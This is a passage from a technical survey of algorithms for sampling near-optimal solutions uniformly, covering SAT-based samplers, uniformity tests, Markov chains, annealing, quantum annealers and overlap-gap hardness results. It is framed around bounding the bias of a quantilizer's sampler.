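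Better solvers may help. *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* (Beame and Sun, 2026) presents Xorcle, a solver that can branch on whole parity equations instead of single variables. Xorcle quickly proves that n + 1 objects can't be matched one to one with n places, which CryptoMiniSat struggles to do. Assigning jobs to positions in a schedule has a similar structure, so Xorcle might be useful there too. However, Beame and Sun tested it on cryptographic, random and specially constructed problems, not as part of a sampler.

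### Testing whether a sampler is uniform

Some samplers rely on statistical tests instead of a proof. QuickSampler uses heuristics to generate candidate solutions quickly, and a SAT solver must then check that they satisfy the constraints. CMSGen's developers made it by adjusting CryptoMiniSat's settings until the output passed a test called Barbarik.

Barbarik compares a sampler with a reference sampler that is supposed to be uniform. It takes one solution from each, builds a new problem whose solutions correspond only to these two, in equal numbers, and checks whether the sampler under test returns both equally often. The test needs few draws, but it assumes that the sampler behaves on the new problem as it does on the original. The result also depends on the reference sampler. Barbarik's developers used SPUR, the sampler built on an exact counter.

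*Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025), by Olivier Zeyen and co-authors, avoids using a reference sampler. It applies five tests to seven samplers:

- **Every solution:** does each solution appear equally often? This needs at least five draws per solution.
- **Even or odd:** is the share of solutions with an even number of "yes" values correct?
- **Variable frequency:** is each variable "yes" as often as it should be?
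- **Number of "yes" values:** does each total appear as often as it should?
- **Repeats:** does the sampler return the same solution too often or too rarely?

The main experiment used 195 problems, including models of configurable software and circuits. For each test, the researchers combined the results across problems into one p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the sampler were uniform. A sampler failed the test if its p-value was 0.01 or less. For the repeats test, the researchers drew enough samples that a uniform sampler would produce about ten repeats.

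| Sampler | Tests passed | Average repeats |
|---|---|---|
| UniGen3 | All five | 10.2 |
| KUS | Every solution, even or odd | 8.8 |
| SPUR | Even or odd | 34.1 |
| Smarch | Repeats | 10.9 |
| STS | Every solution | 16.1 |
| QuickSampler | None | 488 |
| CMSGen | None | 77,232 |

CMSGen's result shows the risk of adjusting a sampler until it passes one test. UniGen3's uniformity came with much slower sampling, however. UniGen3 took 31 hours to draw samples for the variable-frequency test over 183 problems, while CMSGen took less than an hour for 143.

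The failures of KUS and SPUR are more surprising, because both use methods that are exactly uniform in theory. The cause may be bugs, or it may be that the researchers requested solutions in batches of 1,000 and some samplers avoid repeating a solution within a batch. Avoiding repeats might also explain why STS got a p-value of 1.000 for "every solution". Its counts were more even than independent random draws would normally produce, but the test only rejects counts that are too uneven.

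KUS passed all five tests on 900 random problems with only 30 variables each, so success on small problems is weak evidence of success on larger ones. The researchers also kept only problems from which UniGen3 could draw 1,000 solutions within ten minutes and 400 MB of memory, so its result doesn't show how often it would finish on a planner's problem.

### What the tests can miss

Most of these tests check averages, which can be right when the individual probabilities are wrong. Suppose a sampler returns 1234 and 2143 with probability 2/5 each and 1324 with probability 1/5, so M is 2. It never returns 2134 or 1243, yet each of the three swaps occurs exactly as often as in a uniform draw, so the sampler passes the variable-frequency test. The even-or-odd test would catch it, because 80% of its orders have an even number of swaps, compared with 40% in a uniform draw.

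A bias towards a single solution is harder to detect. If the earlier sampler, which favours one ruinous schedule among a million, gave that schedule an extra probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, M would be about 101, adding 6.7 bits of optimization pressure. The repeats test would use about 4,500 draws, and the bias would raise the expected number of repeats only from 10 to 10.1, so the test would almost certainly miss it. Counting how often each solution is drawn would reveal the bias, but needs five million draws, or 58 days at one second each. For larger sets this is infeasible, and the planner has to rely on a proven upper limit such as UniGen's, and on the program implementing the algorithm correctly.

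## Markov chain and annealing samplers

Hash-based samplers call a SAT solver many times for each draw, whereas a Markov chain sampler needs only one near-optimal solution, which an ordinary solver can supply, and a rule for making small random changes. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. After enough steps, the current solution is close to a random draw from a distribution the planner chose in advance, but the hard part is knowing how many steps are enough. Jerrum (2003), in *Counting, Sampling and Integrating*, considers Markov chains by far the most fruitful approach to approximate counting.

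### Walking among the five orders

Suppose the planner starts at 1234 and keeps swapping two neighbouring jobs, choosing at random among the swaps that keep the total completion time at 22 or less. All three swaps from 1234 are permitted, but from 1324 only the swap back to 1234 is, because 3124 and 1342 both score 23. The other three orders have two permitted swaps each. In the long run, the planner spends time at each order in proportion to its number of permitted swaps: 3/10 at 1234, 1/10 at 1324 and 2/10 at each of the others. The maximum density ratio M is therefore 1.5, and the dust spoils the job 30% of the time instead of 20%.

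To correct this, the planner chooses among all three swaps and keeps the current order for that step if the chosen swap would leave the set. Each permitted swap then has probability 1/3 in both directions. If every order has probability 1/5, as much probability moves from one order to another as moves back, a condition called detailed balance. A step therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, which is what it means for the distribution to be stationary.

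The chain converges to its stationary distribution from any start if it can reach every solution from every other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. The uncorrected walk does cycle, because each swap takes it from an order reachable in an even number of swaps to one reachable in an odd number, or back. Letting the walk sometimes stay put breaks the cycle. *Sampling and counting* does the same in a chain on matchings, which adds or removes a random link and stays put if the result isn't a matching.

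The first condition always holds for total completion time on one machine. In any order except shortest-first, some longer job runs directly before a shorter one, and swapping them lowers the total. Repeating such swaps therefore leads from any near-optimal order to the optimum without leaving the near-optimal set. Many other objectives lack this property, and their good solutions can form clusters that small changes don't connect.

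The Metropolis rule extends the method to any target distribution π. The chain proposes a change from x to y, accepts it with probability min(1, π(y)/π(x)), and otherwise stays at x. If the chain proposes y from x and x from y with different probabilities, Hastings's version multiplies the ratio by the probability of proposing x from y divided by the probability of proposing y from x. The rule uses only ratios, so the planner doesn't need to know the size of the set, and non-uniform base distributions are easy to handle. For example, if dispatchers choose 1234 four times as often as 1324, the chain accepts a proposed swap from 1234 to 1324 with probability 1/4.

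### Mixing time

The mixing time is the number of steps a chain needs, from any starting point, to bring its total variation distance from the stationary distribution down to 1/4. Each additional mixing time at least halves the bound on this distance. After 65 mixing times the distance is below 4 × 10^-20, small enough to keep M below 1.1 for any set of orderings of 20 jobs.

In the four-job example, the slowest start is 1324. Ten steps after starting there, the corrected chain is at 1324 with probability 0.226, so M is 1.13. After 20 steps, M is about 1.005.

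Running a chain with the correct stationary distribution on the output of another sampler never raises M, even if the chain mixes slowly. If the starting distribution gives every solution at most M times its stationary probability, then so does the distribution after one step, because each solution receives at most M times the probability it would receive if the chain started from the stationary distribution. A planner could add a few thousand steps to a draw from UniGen, whose M might be as high as 11.3, without weakening the guarantee.

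Starting the chain from a solver's answer is riskier, because M then begins at the size of the whole set and a chain that stops too early favours solutions close to the optimum. This bias isn't visible in the output, since every solution the chain returns is near-optimal. For large sets, only a proof can establish that the chain has run long enough.

### A proof of fast mixing for job orders

Russ Bubley and Martin Dyer gave such a proof in the late 1990s for all orders of n jobs that satisfy a set of precedence constraints. Their chain picks neighbouring positions p and p + 1 with probability proportional to p(n − p), so it picks pairs near the middle of the schedule most often. If the constraints allow, it then swaps the two jobs with probability 1/2.

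The proof imagines two copies of the chain that share their random choices. One copy starts from a uniform draw and therefore stays uniform. The total variation distance of the other copy from uniform is at most the probability that the two haven't yet met. It is enough to study copies that differ only in that two jobs, A and B, have exchanged places, k positions apart:

- **Picks just inside the gap** move A or B one place towards the other in both copies, so k falls by 1 if the coin shows heads. No constraint can block this. Any job between A and B runs after A in one copy and before it in the other, so no constraint links the two, and the same holds for B.
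- **Picks just outside the gap** raise the distance by at most 1, again only on heads.
- **All other picks** have the same effect on both copies.
- **If A and B are neighbours**, a pick of their two positions makes the copies meet. The copies use opposite coin results for this pick, so exactly one of them swaps.

With probabilities proportional to p(n − p), the inside picks outweigh the outside ones, and each step multiplies the expected distance by 1 − 6/(n³ − n). Two orders are at most n(n − 1)/2 neighbouring swaps apart, so after t steps the total variation distance is at most n(n − 1)/2 × (1 − 6/(n³ − n))^t. For 20 jobs, about 66,400 steps bring it below 4 × 10^-20, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second.

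Adding a limit on the objective breaks the argument at the first of the four points. Moving A towards B might exceed the limit in one copy but not in the other, which would push the copies apart. The theorem therefore gives the planner a fast sampler for the base distribution, but not for the near-optimal set. Combined with rejection sampling, the base sampler is enough when q is fairly large.

### From the Gibbs distribution to a threshold

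Many Markov chain samplers target the Gibbs distribution for some β instead of using a strict limit. The Metropolis rule then accepts every improvement, and accepts a change that adds d hours with probability exp(−βd). The chain can pass through poor solutions on its way between good ones, unlike a chain confined to the near-optimal set.

Within the near-optimal set, however, the Gibbs distribution favours the best solutions. To make it uniform up to a threshold t, the planner keeps a draw of score s with probability exp(β(s − t)) if s is at most t, and otherwise discards it. With β = 1 and t = 22:

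| Orders | Score | Gibbs probability of each | Chance of keeping it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 20 | 0.400 | 0.135 | 0.054 |
| 2134, 1324, 1243 | 21 | 0.147 | 0.368 | 0.054 |
| 2143 | 22 | 0.054 | 1 | 0.054 |
| The other 19 | 23 to 30 | 0.104 together | 0 | 0 |

The planner keeps about 27% of the draws, and these are exactly uniform over the five orders.

Without the rejection step, the Gibbs distribution gives 1234 a probability 9.6 times its base probability, so the factor in the cost guarantee is 9.6 instead of 4.8. The average score is 20.9, which is worse than the 20.6 that a quantilizer with the same factor would average.

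The planner keeps 21% of draws at β = 0, where the method is plain shuffling, about 38% near β = 0.5, and 1% at β = 3, where 87% of the draws are 1234. It keeps the most draws at the β where the average Gibbs score equals the threshold.

For some problems, the planner must discard nearly every draw even at the best β. Suppose 1,000 solutions score 100, another 1,000 score 110, and 10^15 score 120, and the planner wants a uniform draw from those that score 110 or less. At small β, nearly every draw scores 120. At large β, nearly every draw scores 100, and the planner must discard almost all of these to avoid favouring the best solutions. At the best value, β = 1.38, half of the draws score 100, half score 120, and almost none score 110. The planner still keeps only about one draw in a million, because the number of solutions grows so abruptly above the threshold. A chain confined to scores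 of 110 or less would avoid the rejections, but might not be able to move between the good solutions.

### Why low temperatures are hard

The example of the workshop with shared tools shows why sampling at a low enough temperature is as hard as optimizing. Each valid selection of jobs is an independent set in the network of conflicts, and raising the weight w per job lowers the temperature, because the inverse temperature is β = ln w.

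There are at most 2^n selections of n jobs, so with w = 2^(n+1), all the selections smaller than the maximum size together weigh at most half as much as one selection of maximum size. A draw therefore has maximum size with probability at least 2/3. Finding a selection of maximum size is NP-hard, even when no job conflicts with more than three others, so sampling at this temperature is also NP-hard, whether or not the sampler is a Markov chain.

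Uniform sampling can be just as hard. If we replace each job with n + 1 copies that don't conflict with one another, but do conflict with every copy of any job the original conflicted with, then choosing a job in the original problem corresponds to 2^(n+1) − 1 ways of choosing at least one of its copies. A uniform draw from the enlarged problem therefore gives a low-temperature draw from the original one.

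### Annealing and tempering

Simulated annealing runs a Metropolis chain while lowering the temperature in steps. It usually returns the best solution it has seen, and users repeat it from different starting points. Mandrà, Zhu and Katzgraber (2016) point out in *Exponentially Biased Ground-State Sampling of Quantum Annealing Machines with Transverse-Field Driving Hamiltonians* that sufficiently slow cooling provably finds an optimum but takes impractically long. Faster cooling can still often find one, but the probability of each solution then depends on how easily the search reaches it.

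In the four-job example, a search with instant cooling always finds a near-optimal order but doesn't sample those orders uniformly. The search starts from a random order, makes random swaps that lower the total, and stops as soon as the total is 22 or less. It returns 1324 in 34% of runs, 2134 and 1243 in 23% each, 2143 in 15%, and 1234 in only 4%, so M is 1.7. The optimum, 1234, is rare because every path to it from outside the near-optimal set passes through another near-optimal order, where the search stops. If the search instead continues until no swap lowers the total, it always returns 1234 and M is 5.

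Parallel tempering runs several chains at fixed temperatures and sometimes exchanges their solutions. It always makes an exchange that gives the colder chain the better solution. Otherwise, it makes the exchange with probability exp(−Δβ × d), where Δβ is the difference between the chains' β values and d is the difference between the solutions' scores. For chains at β = 1 and β = 0.3 and a score difference of two hours, the probability is 25%. The cold chains refine solutions that the hot chains find by moving freely. Because the exchange rule satisfies detailed balance, each chain keeps its own Gibbs distribution as its stationary distribution, so fairness depends only on running the chains long enough.

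Population annealing starts with many random solutions instead. Each time it raises β, it copies or deletes solutions at random, so that each solution's expected number of copies is proportional to its weight, exp(−Δβ × objective). If β rises by 0.5, an order that scores 21 gets on average 2.7 times as many copies as one that scores 23. Each copy then takes some Metropolis steps. The average weight at each stage estimates the factor by which the Gibbs distribution's normalizing sum has changed, and the planner can work out q from these estimates. With a small population, most of the final solutions may descend from a few ancestors, so 1,000 copies can give much less information than 1,000 independent draws.

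### Quantum annealers and equally good solutions

A quantum annealer represents each yes-or-no variable with a quantum bit. It begins with a strong transverse field, which lets the bits flip between their two values. It then weakens the field while strengthening the couplings that represent the objective. The optimal solutions, called ground states, all have the same score, so any difference in their probabilities is the sampler's bias.

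Mandrà and colleagues measured this bias on the D-Wave 2X. Their problems had up to 968 variables, with couplings of different strengths that favored equal or opposite values in each linked pair. They first collected the ground states using parallel tempering with an additional move between copies, though they couldn't guarantee that they had found them all. They then took 100,000 readings per problem from the annealer. Some ground states appeared more than 100 times as often as others, and neither annealing ten times longer nor adding noise made the sampling much more even. Two classical methods sampled the same ground states almost evenly.

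If the most likely solution is 100 times as likely as the least likely one, M can be anywhere from just above 1 to almost 100, depending on how many solutions the annealer oversamples. An M near 100 would add 6.6 bits of optimization pressure.

Newer hardware finds optima more often but is still biased. Hitomi and Ohzeki (2026), in *Optimization versus fair sampling in quantum annealing*, used rings of variables whose ground states they could derive exactly. They compared 3,000 readings from a D-Wave Advantage with 3,000 runs of simulated annealing. A limited number of draws looks uneven even if the sampler is perfect, so the last column gives the distance that uniform draws would show on average with the same number of successes:

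| Problem | Sampler | Runs that reached an optimum | Total variation distance from uniform | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 variables, 160 optima | D-Wave | 86.9% | 0.317 | 0.10 |
| 160 variables, 160 optima | Simulated annealing | 51.9% | 0.136 | 0.13 |
| 83 variables, 166 optima | D-Wave | 39.4% | 0.300 | 0.15 |
| 83 variables, 166 optima | Simulated annealing | 2.3% | 0.639 | 0.66 |
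| 162 variables, 2 optima | D-Wave | 49.6% | 0.419 | 0.01 |
| 162 variables, 2 optima | Simulated annealing | 14.9% | 0.009 | 0.02 |

Simulated annealing shows no clear bias on any of these problems. Even its distance of 0.639 is about what 69 uniform draws from 166 solutions would give. The D-Wave machine is clearly biased on all three. On the problem with two optima, which are mirror images of each other, it returned one of them 92% of the time.

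Better optimization didn't reduce the bias. Pausing the anneal for 100 microseconds on the 83-variable problem raised the success rate from 42% to 86%. The distance from uniform also rose, from 0.231 to 0.308, although having more successes should have lowered the part of that distance due to chance. Hitomi and Ohzeki can't tell how much of the bias comes from the hardware's imprecise controls, the layout of the problem on the chip, or the late stage of the anneal.

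Some of the bias would remain on perfect hardware. In *Interpretation of Unfair Sampling in Quantum Annealing by Node Centrality*, Maruyama and Ohzeki (2026) link ground states that differ by a small change and relate their probabilities to eigenvector centrality. A state has high centrality when its neighbours do too. Suppose the five near-optimal orders were tied and the annealer used their three-digit swap codes. In the simplest version of the theory, a slow, noiseless anneal returns each order with probability proportional to the square of its centrality. That gives 31% for 1234, 22% each for 2134 and 1243, 19% for 2143 and 7% for 1324. Like the uncorrected walk, the anneal favours well-connected orders. A sixth tied solution with no links to the others would have probability zero.

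More complex quantum fluctuations could in principle link more of the ground states. *Uncertain fate of fair sampling in quantum annealing* (2018) reports that they improve fairness on some small problems but gives several counterexamples where the bias remains.

### QAOA and neutral atoms

The quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA) runs on general-purpose quantum computers. It alternates between a step that depends on the objective and a step that mixes the solutions, for a chosen number of rounds. *Biased Degenerate Ground-State Sampling of Small Ising Models with Converged QAOA* (Pelofske, 2024) simulated it on every five-variable problem of a simple type. QAOA sampled the optima with unequal probabilities in 2,073 of the 7,200 problems with exactly two optima, and in every problem with three or six. In some cases, the probability of certain optima fell almost to zero as the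 average score converged to the best possible.

A different mixing step, the Grover mixer, gives equal probability to all solutions with the same score. On Pelofske's test problems, it needed more rounds to converge, and each round requires a more complex circuit. *Fair sampling with temperature-targeted QAOA based on quantum-classical correspondence theory* (2026) changes the objective step so that the output approaches a Gibbs distribution at a chosen temperature. In simulations, the optima became equally likely.

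Neutral-atom machines hold atoms in a plane and excite them with lasers. Two nearby atoms are very unlikely to be excited at once, so the machine searches for large independent sets. *Efficient Ground-State Manifold Amplification for Rydberg Atom Arrays via Houdayer Cluster Updates* (Ochoa, Schuetz and Katzgraber, 2026) examines data from QuEra's Aquila machine on 43 problems with 7 to 231 atoms. The machine returned 2 to 493 distinct solutions per problem, and on eight problems it never reached the optimum. One problem with 137 atoms has about 770 million optimal solutions, of which the machine found 165.

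Ochoa and colleagues then recombined these solutions on a laptop. The atoms on which two solutions differ usually fall into separate clusters, and each cluster can be exchanged independently, so c clusters give 2^c solutions. For the 137-atom problem, this turned 165 solutions into almost two million, or 0.26% of the total. If a planner saved that list and always drew uniformly from it, M would be about 390, adding 8.6 bits of pressure. Drawing from a new machine run each time could be much better or worse, because M would depend on the machine's probabilities, which the study didn't measure.

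When a problem doesn't match the atoms' geometry, programmers can add extra atoms so that the best arrangement still corresponds to the best solution. But *Iterative Optimization with Partial Convergence Guarantees on Neutral Atom Quantum Computers* (Perron, Bérubé-Lauzière and Drouin-Touchette, 2026) cites earlier work showing that near-optimal arrangements then correspond to solutions of roughly random quality. Such an encoding is therefore of little use to a quantilizer, even though it works for finding an optimum.

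### Correcting a biased sampler with a Markov chain

A planner can use a biased quantum sampler to propose changes and correct the bias with the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Nakano and Fujii (2025) tested this in simulation in *Fair sampling of ground-state configurations using hybrid quantum-classical MCMC algorithms*. The rule requires the probability of each proposal, so they trained a neural network to imitate QAOA's output and used the network's probabilities. On five-variable problems, the correction made sampling nearly uniform.

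Nakano and Fujii also tried random logic problems with 8 to 16 variables. Many of the 2-SAT problems, in which each clause has two variables, have many solutions, and the network alone often missed some of them. With ordinary single-variable flips added, the chain found every solution to every 2-SAT problem and sampled them about as evenly as a strong version of parallel tempering. On 3-SAT, the combined method still missed solutions in some problems, and each of these problems had some solutions very different from its others. They measured fairness by dividing the highest solution probability by the lowest, and left out problems where a chain had missed a solution.

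Missing one isolated solution in a large set barely raises a quantilizer's M. But if the solver returns that solution as the chain's starting point and the chain never leaves it, every draw is the same solution and M equals the size of the set.

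## Clustered solution spaces and the overlap gap property

A Markov chain moves through the near-optimal set in small steps, so it needs good solutions that lie close to other good solutions. In some large random problems, almost no good solution has another one nearby. For some of these problems, fast algorithms still find good solutions, but only from a tiny, unrepresentative part of the set.

### Overlap, clusters and frozen variables

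The overlap of two solutions measures how much they have in common. For job orders, it can be the share of job pairs that run in the same relative order. The orders 1324 and 2143 differ on three of the six pairs, so their distance is 3 and their overlap is 1/2. For solutions with yes-or-no variables, the overlap is usually the share of variables that match minus the share that differ. This overlap is 1 for identical solutions and about 0 for two random ones.

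A cluster is a group of solutions connected by small changes, with every intermediate step also a solution. *Binary perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) defines a small change as a change to one variable. If a small change is instead a swap of two neighbouring jobs, the five near-optimal orders form a single cluster.

In many random problems, the solution set shatters as constraints are added. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a split into exponentially many clusters, separated by distances that grow in proportion to the number of variables. A variable is frozen in a cluster if it has the same value in all the cluster's solutions. In random graph colouring, for example, shattering and freezing both appear well before there are too many constraints for any solution to exist.

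### The overlap gap

Suppose a van serves ten shops around a lake. Every short route visits them clockwise or anticlockwise, with at most three of the 45 pairs of shops out of sequence. Two clockwise routes then differ on at most 6 pairs, while a clockwise and an anticlockwise route differ on at least 39, so no two short routes differ on between 7 and 38 pairs.

This is an overlap gap. According to *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021), the property holds when any two solutions with scores close enough to the optimum are either at most ν₁ apart or at least ν₂ apart, where ν₁ < ν₂. A problem with many local optima can still lack the property, because its near-optimal solutions might occur at every distance from one another.

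Minimizing total completion time on one machine never produces an overlap gap, because swaps of adjacent jobs connect all the near-optimal orders. Each swap changes the distance from the starting order by exactly one, so a path of swaps can't skip a distance.

### Why a gap defeats stable algorithms

Clustering only suggested that a problem would be hard. The overlap gap, as *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) explains, gives a proof for certain classes of algorithms. The argument applies to stable algorithms, whose output changes little when the input changes a little. Take two unrelated random instances and turn the first into the second through many small changes. Run the algorithm on every instance along the way, using the same random numbers each time. The proof needs four premises:

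1. Any near-optimal solution of one instance on the path and any near-optimal solution of another are at most ν₁ apart or at least ν₂ apart.
2. Near-optimal solutions of the first and last instances are always at least ν₂ apart.
3. The algorithm's output moves by less than ν₂ − ν₁ at each step.
4. The algorithm returns a near-optimal solution for every instance on the path.

The distance between the current output and the first output starts at 0 and, by the second premise, ends at ν₂ or more. By the third premise, it can't jump across the gap, so at some step it falls strictly between ν₁ and ν₂. But both outputs are near-optimal by the fourth premise, and the first premise rules out that distance between near-optimal solutions. So if the first two premises hold, no algorithm can satisfy both the third and the fourth.

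The first two are properties of the problem, and *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) treats them as separate conditions. The lake example shows why the second is necessary. If clockwise routes stay short however the road lengths change, an algorithm that always sends the driver clockwise is stable and always succeeds, despite the gap.

Because of the fourth premise, this simple version rules out only algorithms that succeed almost always. An algorithm that fails 1% of the time might fail somewhere on most 100-step paths. Gong and colleagues still consider such results good evidence of hardness, because fast algorithms for easy random problems usually succeed with probability close to 1.

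In one well-studied case, a workshop wants to run as many jobs as possible at once without tool conflicts. A local algorithm decides whether to run each job by looking only at nearby conflicts. On large, sparse random networks of conflicts, such algorithms can select about half as many jobs as the optimum. The original overlap gap argument showed that they can't select more than 1/2 + 1/(2√2), or about 85%, of the optimum, and later work lowered this limit to half.

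The argument doesn't apply to algorithms that aren't stable. An exact solver can return a completely different schedule after a tiny change in the data, although it may take exponential time. The argument also doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, which is fast. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) points out that Gaussian elimination finds solutions to random XORSAT, where every constraint is a parity constraint, even when those solutions are frozen.

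### Finding and sampling have different barriers

An overlap gap restricts every near-optimal solution, including the rarest. If a few solutions lie outside the usual pattern, a stable algorithm may be able to find them, and the barrier to finding a near-optimal solution disappears. These rare solutions don't help a sampler, because it has to return typical ones.

However, isolation alone doesn't make sampling hard. In one version of random XORSAT, the distance between any two solutions grows in proportion to the number of variables. A planner can still sample solutions uniformly by solving the equations with Gaussian elimination and tossing a fair coin for each free variable, so the maximum density ratio M is 1.

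### Disorder chaos

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model comes from the physics of disordered magnets, but it also describes a planning problem. Suppose each of n jobs goes on the morning or the afternoon shift. Every pair of jobs has a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The objective falls by that number if the two share a shift and rises by it if they don't.

*Sampling from the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Gibbs measure via algorithmic stochastic localization* (El Alaoui, Montanari and Sellke, 2022) gives a sampler for this model's Gibbs distribution. The sampler keeps a number for each job that measures its tilt towards one shift. At each step, it estimates the jobs' average shifts under a Gibbs distribution tilted by the current numbers, then moves the numbers towards these averages and adds random noise. If the averages were exact and the steps small enough, the numbers would eventually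 determine a single solution, drawn with the correct Gibbs probability.

The values of β where this works can be converted into optimization pressure. For β up to 1 and large n, the solutions at least as good as a typical Gibbs draw make up a share of about exp(−β²n/4) of all assignments. Applied to 100 jobs, this gives:

| β | Pressure for 100 jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Up to 2.3 bits | A chain that changes one job at a time mixes quickly |
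| Below 1/2 | Up to 9.0 bits | The new sampler takes time of order n² |
| 1/2 to 1 | 9.0 to 36.1 bits | In 2022, its developers expected it to work here too |
| Above 1 | More than 36.1 bits | No stable sampler works |

The last row follows from disorder chaos, meaning that a small change in the random pair numbers completely changes which solutions are likely. For β above 1, two draws from the same instance typically have an overlap clearly different from 0. But if we change the pair numbers slightly, a draw from the old instance and one from the new have an overlap close to 0, so the two Gibbs distributions must be far apart, however small the change.

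A stable sampler can't reproduce this jump. Suppose the true distributions are 0.5 apart and the sampler's two output distributions are only 0.1 apart. By the triangle inequality, its errors on the two instances add up to at least 0.4. Both instances are equally typical, so the average error is at least 0.2. *Sampling from Mean-Field Gibbs Measures via Diffusion Processes* (2023) applies the same approach to a wider class of models, including some where the obstacle is shattering.

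Distance here means normalized Wasserstein distance, which pairs the sampler's draws with true draws as favourably as possible and measures how many jobs still differ. Closeness in this distance is a weak standard for a quantilizer. At β = 0, all assignments of 1,000 jobs should be equally likely. A sampler that always puts the first 20 jobs on the morning shift gets only 1% of jobs wrong on average, but its M is 2^20, or about a million. The theorem for β below 1/2 therefore doesn't ensure that the sampler keeps the quantilizer's cost guarantee.

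### Random k-SAT

In random k-SAT, each clause rules out one combination of values for k randomly chosen variables. The density α is the number of clauses per variable. He, Li and Yang (2026), in *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions*, prove that a fast sampler works for k of at least 2^20 and densities up to 2^k/k^16. For large k, the main densities are:

| Clauses per variable | What happens there |
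|---|---|
| 2^(0.039k) | Limit of a nearly linear-time sampler from 2024 |
| 2^k/k^16 | Limit of the 2026 sampler |
| About 2^k ln k/k | Solutions separate into clusters, and the best proven search algorithm stops |
| About 2^k ln 2 | Solutions cease to exist |

At k = 2^20, the density where clusters form is about 10^91 times the sampler's limit, though on a logarithmic scale the limit is only 0.03% lower. Algorithms provably find solutions between the two densities, but the theorem doesn't cover sampling there. Gong and colleagues cite a long-standing conjecture from physics that a broad class of Markov chains can sample up to the clustering density and no further.

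The sampler by He and colleagues first separates the variables that appear in unusually many clauses, together with those they strongly influence. These variables form small groups, and a Markov chain updates one group at a time. A second procedure then fills in the other variables. The running time grows slightly faster than n², whereas a 2025 sampler with a similar density limit had an exponent that increased with k and α.

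The output is within a total variation distance δ of uniform, where δ can be as small as any fixed power of 1/n. This guarantee is too weak to keep M small, because the number of solutions N grows exponentially with n, and so does the bound 1 + δN. The theorem also does not cover clauses of ordinary length, since 2^20 is more than a million variables per clause.

### The symmetric binary perceptron

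The symmetric binary perceptron gives the clearest example of a difference in difficulty between finding a solution and sampling one. In this model, a depot divides n parcels between two vans. Each parcel has m random measurements with mean 0 and variance 1, such as its weight and volume relative to an average parcel. For each measurement, the two vans' totals may differ by at most κ√n. The model's density is α = m/n.

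For κ = 1, a random split satisfies one constraint with probability 0.6827, so the expected number of solutions is about 2^n × 0.6827^m. This number grows with n when α is below 1.82, and large instances in that range almost certainly have solutions. With 1,000 parcels and 500 measurements, there should be about 10^218 solutions. Drawing uniformly from them would apply 275 bits of optimization pressure.

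#### Almost every solution is isolated

In a typical solution, around √n of the differences are very close to their limits. Moving one parcel changes each of these by a small random amount, and each has a fair chance of going over. The probability that none does is about exp(−c√n) for some constant c, so when n is large, probably none of the n possible moves works. If k parcels move, the probability falls to exp(−c√(nk)), which is small enough to outweigh the number of ways to choose the parcels as long as k is a small enough fraction of n.

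Gong and Li make this reasoning rigorous for a broad family of perceptrons. They prove that at every positive density where solutions exist, all but a fraction exp(−c√n) of solutions have no other solution within distance δn. Earlier work had proved this kind of isolation for the symmetric model.

#### Why finding a solution is still easy

Abbe and colleagues prove that, at low enough density, some solutions form a cluster that stretches across the whole space. Moving one parcel at a time, one can travel within it between two solutions that differ on every parcel. Their algorithm finds a solution in this cluster in time of order n²:

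1. Assign most of the parcels arbitrarily.
2. Select the measurements with the largest differences between the vans.
3. For each parcel in the next batch, let the selected measurements vote for the van that would reduce their difference, and follow the majority.
4. Repeat with fewer measurements and a smaller batch.

The first and last rounds use a weighted vote so that small differences don't overshoot. Other fast heuristics also seem to find solutions in dense regions, based on evidence from statistical physics described in *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023). These heuristics stop working as the constraint density rises.

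#### Why M is exponential

Every solution in the wide cluster has another member at least n/2 away. The path between them changes one parcel at a time, so it passes through solutions at every smaller distance from the first. Gong and Li show that solutions with another solution between θn and δn away, for fixed θ below δ, make up a share of at most exp(−cn), with a different constant c. Every solution in the cluster is of this kind, so the cluster is at most that share of the solution set.

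If the algorithm picks each solution with at most M times its uniform probability, it lands in the cluster with probability at most M × exp(−cn). It almost always lands there, so M is at least about exp(cn). The added optimization pressure therefore grows in proportion to the number of parcels.

The proof doesn't give a practical value for c, but a related calculation shows how large the bias could be. Abbe and colleagues' algorithm works with thresholds below 90% of the limit κ√n, so its solutions probably have some slack on every constraint. For κ = 1, a random split meets the 90% limit with probability 0.6319, compared with 0.6827 for the full limit. With 1,000 measurements, solutions that meet all the tighter limits make up about (0.6319/0.6827)^1000, or 3 × 10^-34, of the total, apart from a factor that grows polynomially in n. An algorithm that always returned such solutions would add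 about 112 bits.

The quantilizer's guarantee has to cover any hidden cost, including one that falls mainly on solutions with slack, even though slack might be useful if, for instance, some parcels were weighed wrongly.

#### Stable samplers fail at every density

*Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (El Alaoui and Gamarnik, 2024) proves that the uniform distribution over solutions has the same kind of chaos as the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at low temperature. After a tiny random change to the measurements, a typical solution to the original problem violates some constraint and has no solution to the changed problem nearby. The uniform distribution therefore moves a long way, and a stable sampler's output can't change enough to match it. The result holds at every density where solutions exist. It also covers Boolean circuits of limited depth and size,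 which are stable on average.

Common sampling methods fall into the stable class if their internal estimates vary smoothly with the input. One such method chooses a van for each parcel in turn, using estimated probabilities. A Metropolis chain confined to the solution set fails for the simpler reason that it can't leave an isolated solution. El Alaoui and Gamarnik believe that no polynomial-time sampler exists at any density, but proving this would separate P from #P, which is far beyond current methods.

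Their theorem alone doesn't imply that M is large. A sampler uniform over half the solutions could be far from the intended distribution and still have M = 2. A stronger conclusion holds for the asymmetric perceptron, where each total has only a lower limit. Gong and colleagues prove that a stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never returns an isolated one. Gong and Li combine this with their own theorem, which confines the output almost entirely to a fraction exp(−c√n) of the solutions. M is therefore at least about exp(c√n) for every such algorithm, at every density where it succeeds.

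Gong and colleagues show that a stable algorithm locates an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842, which does not rule out stable algorithms that succeed less often. They leave open whether the true limit is close to zero.

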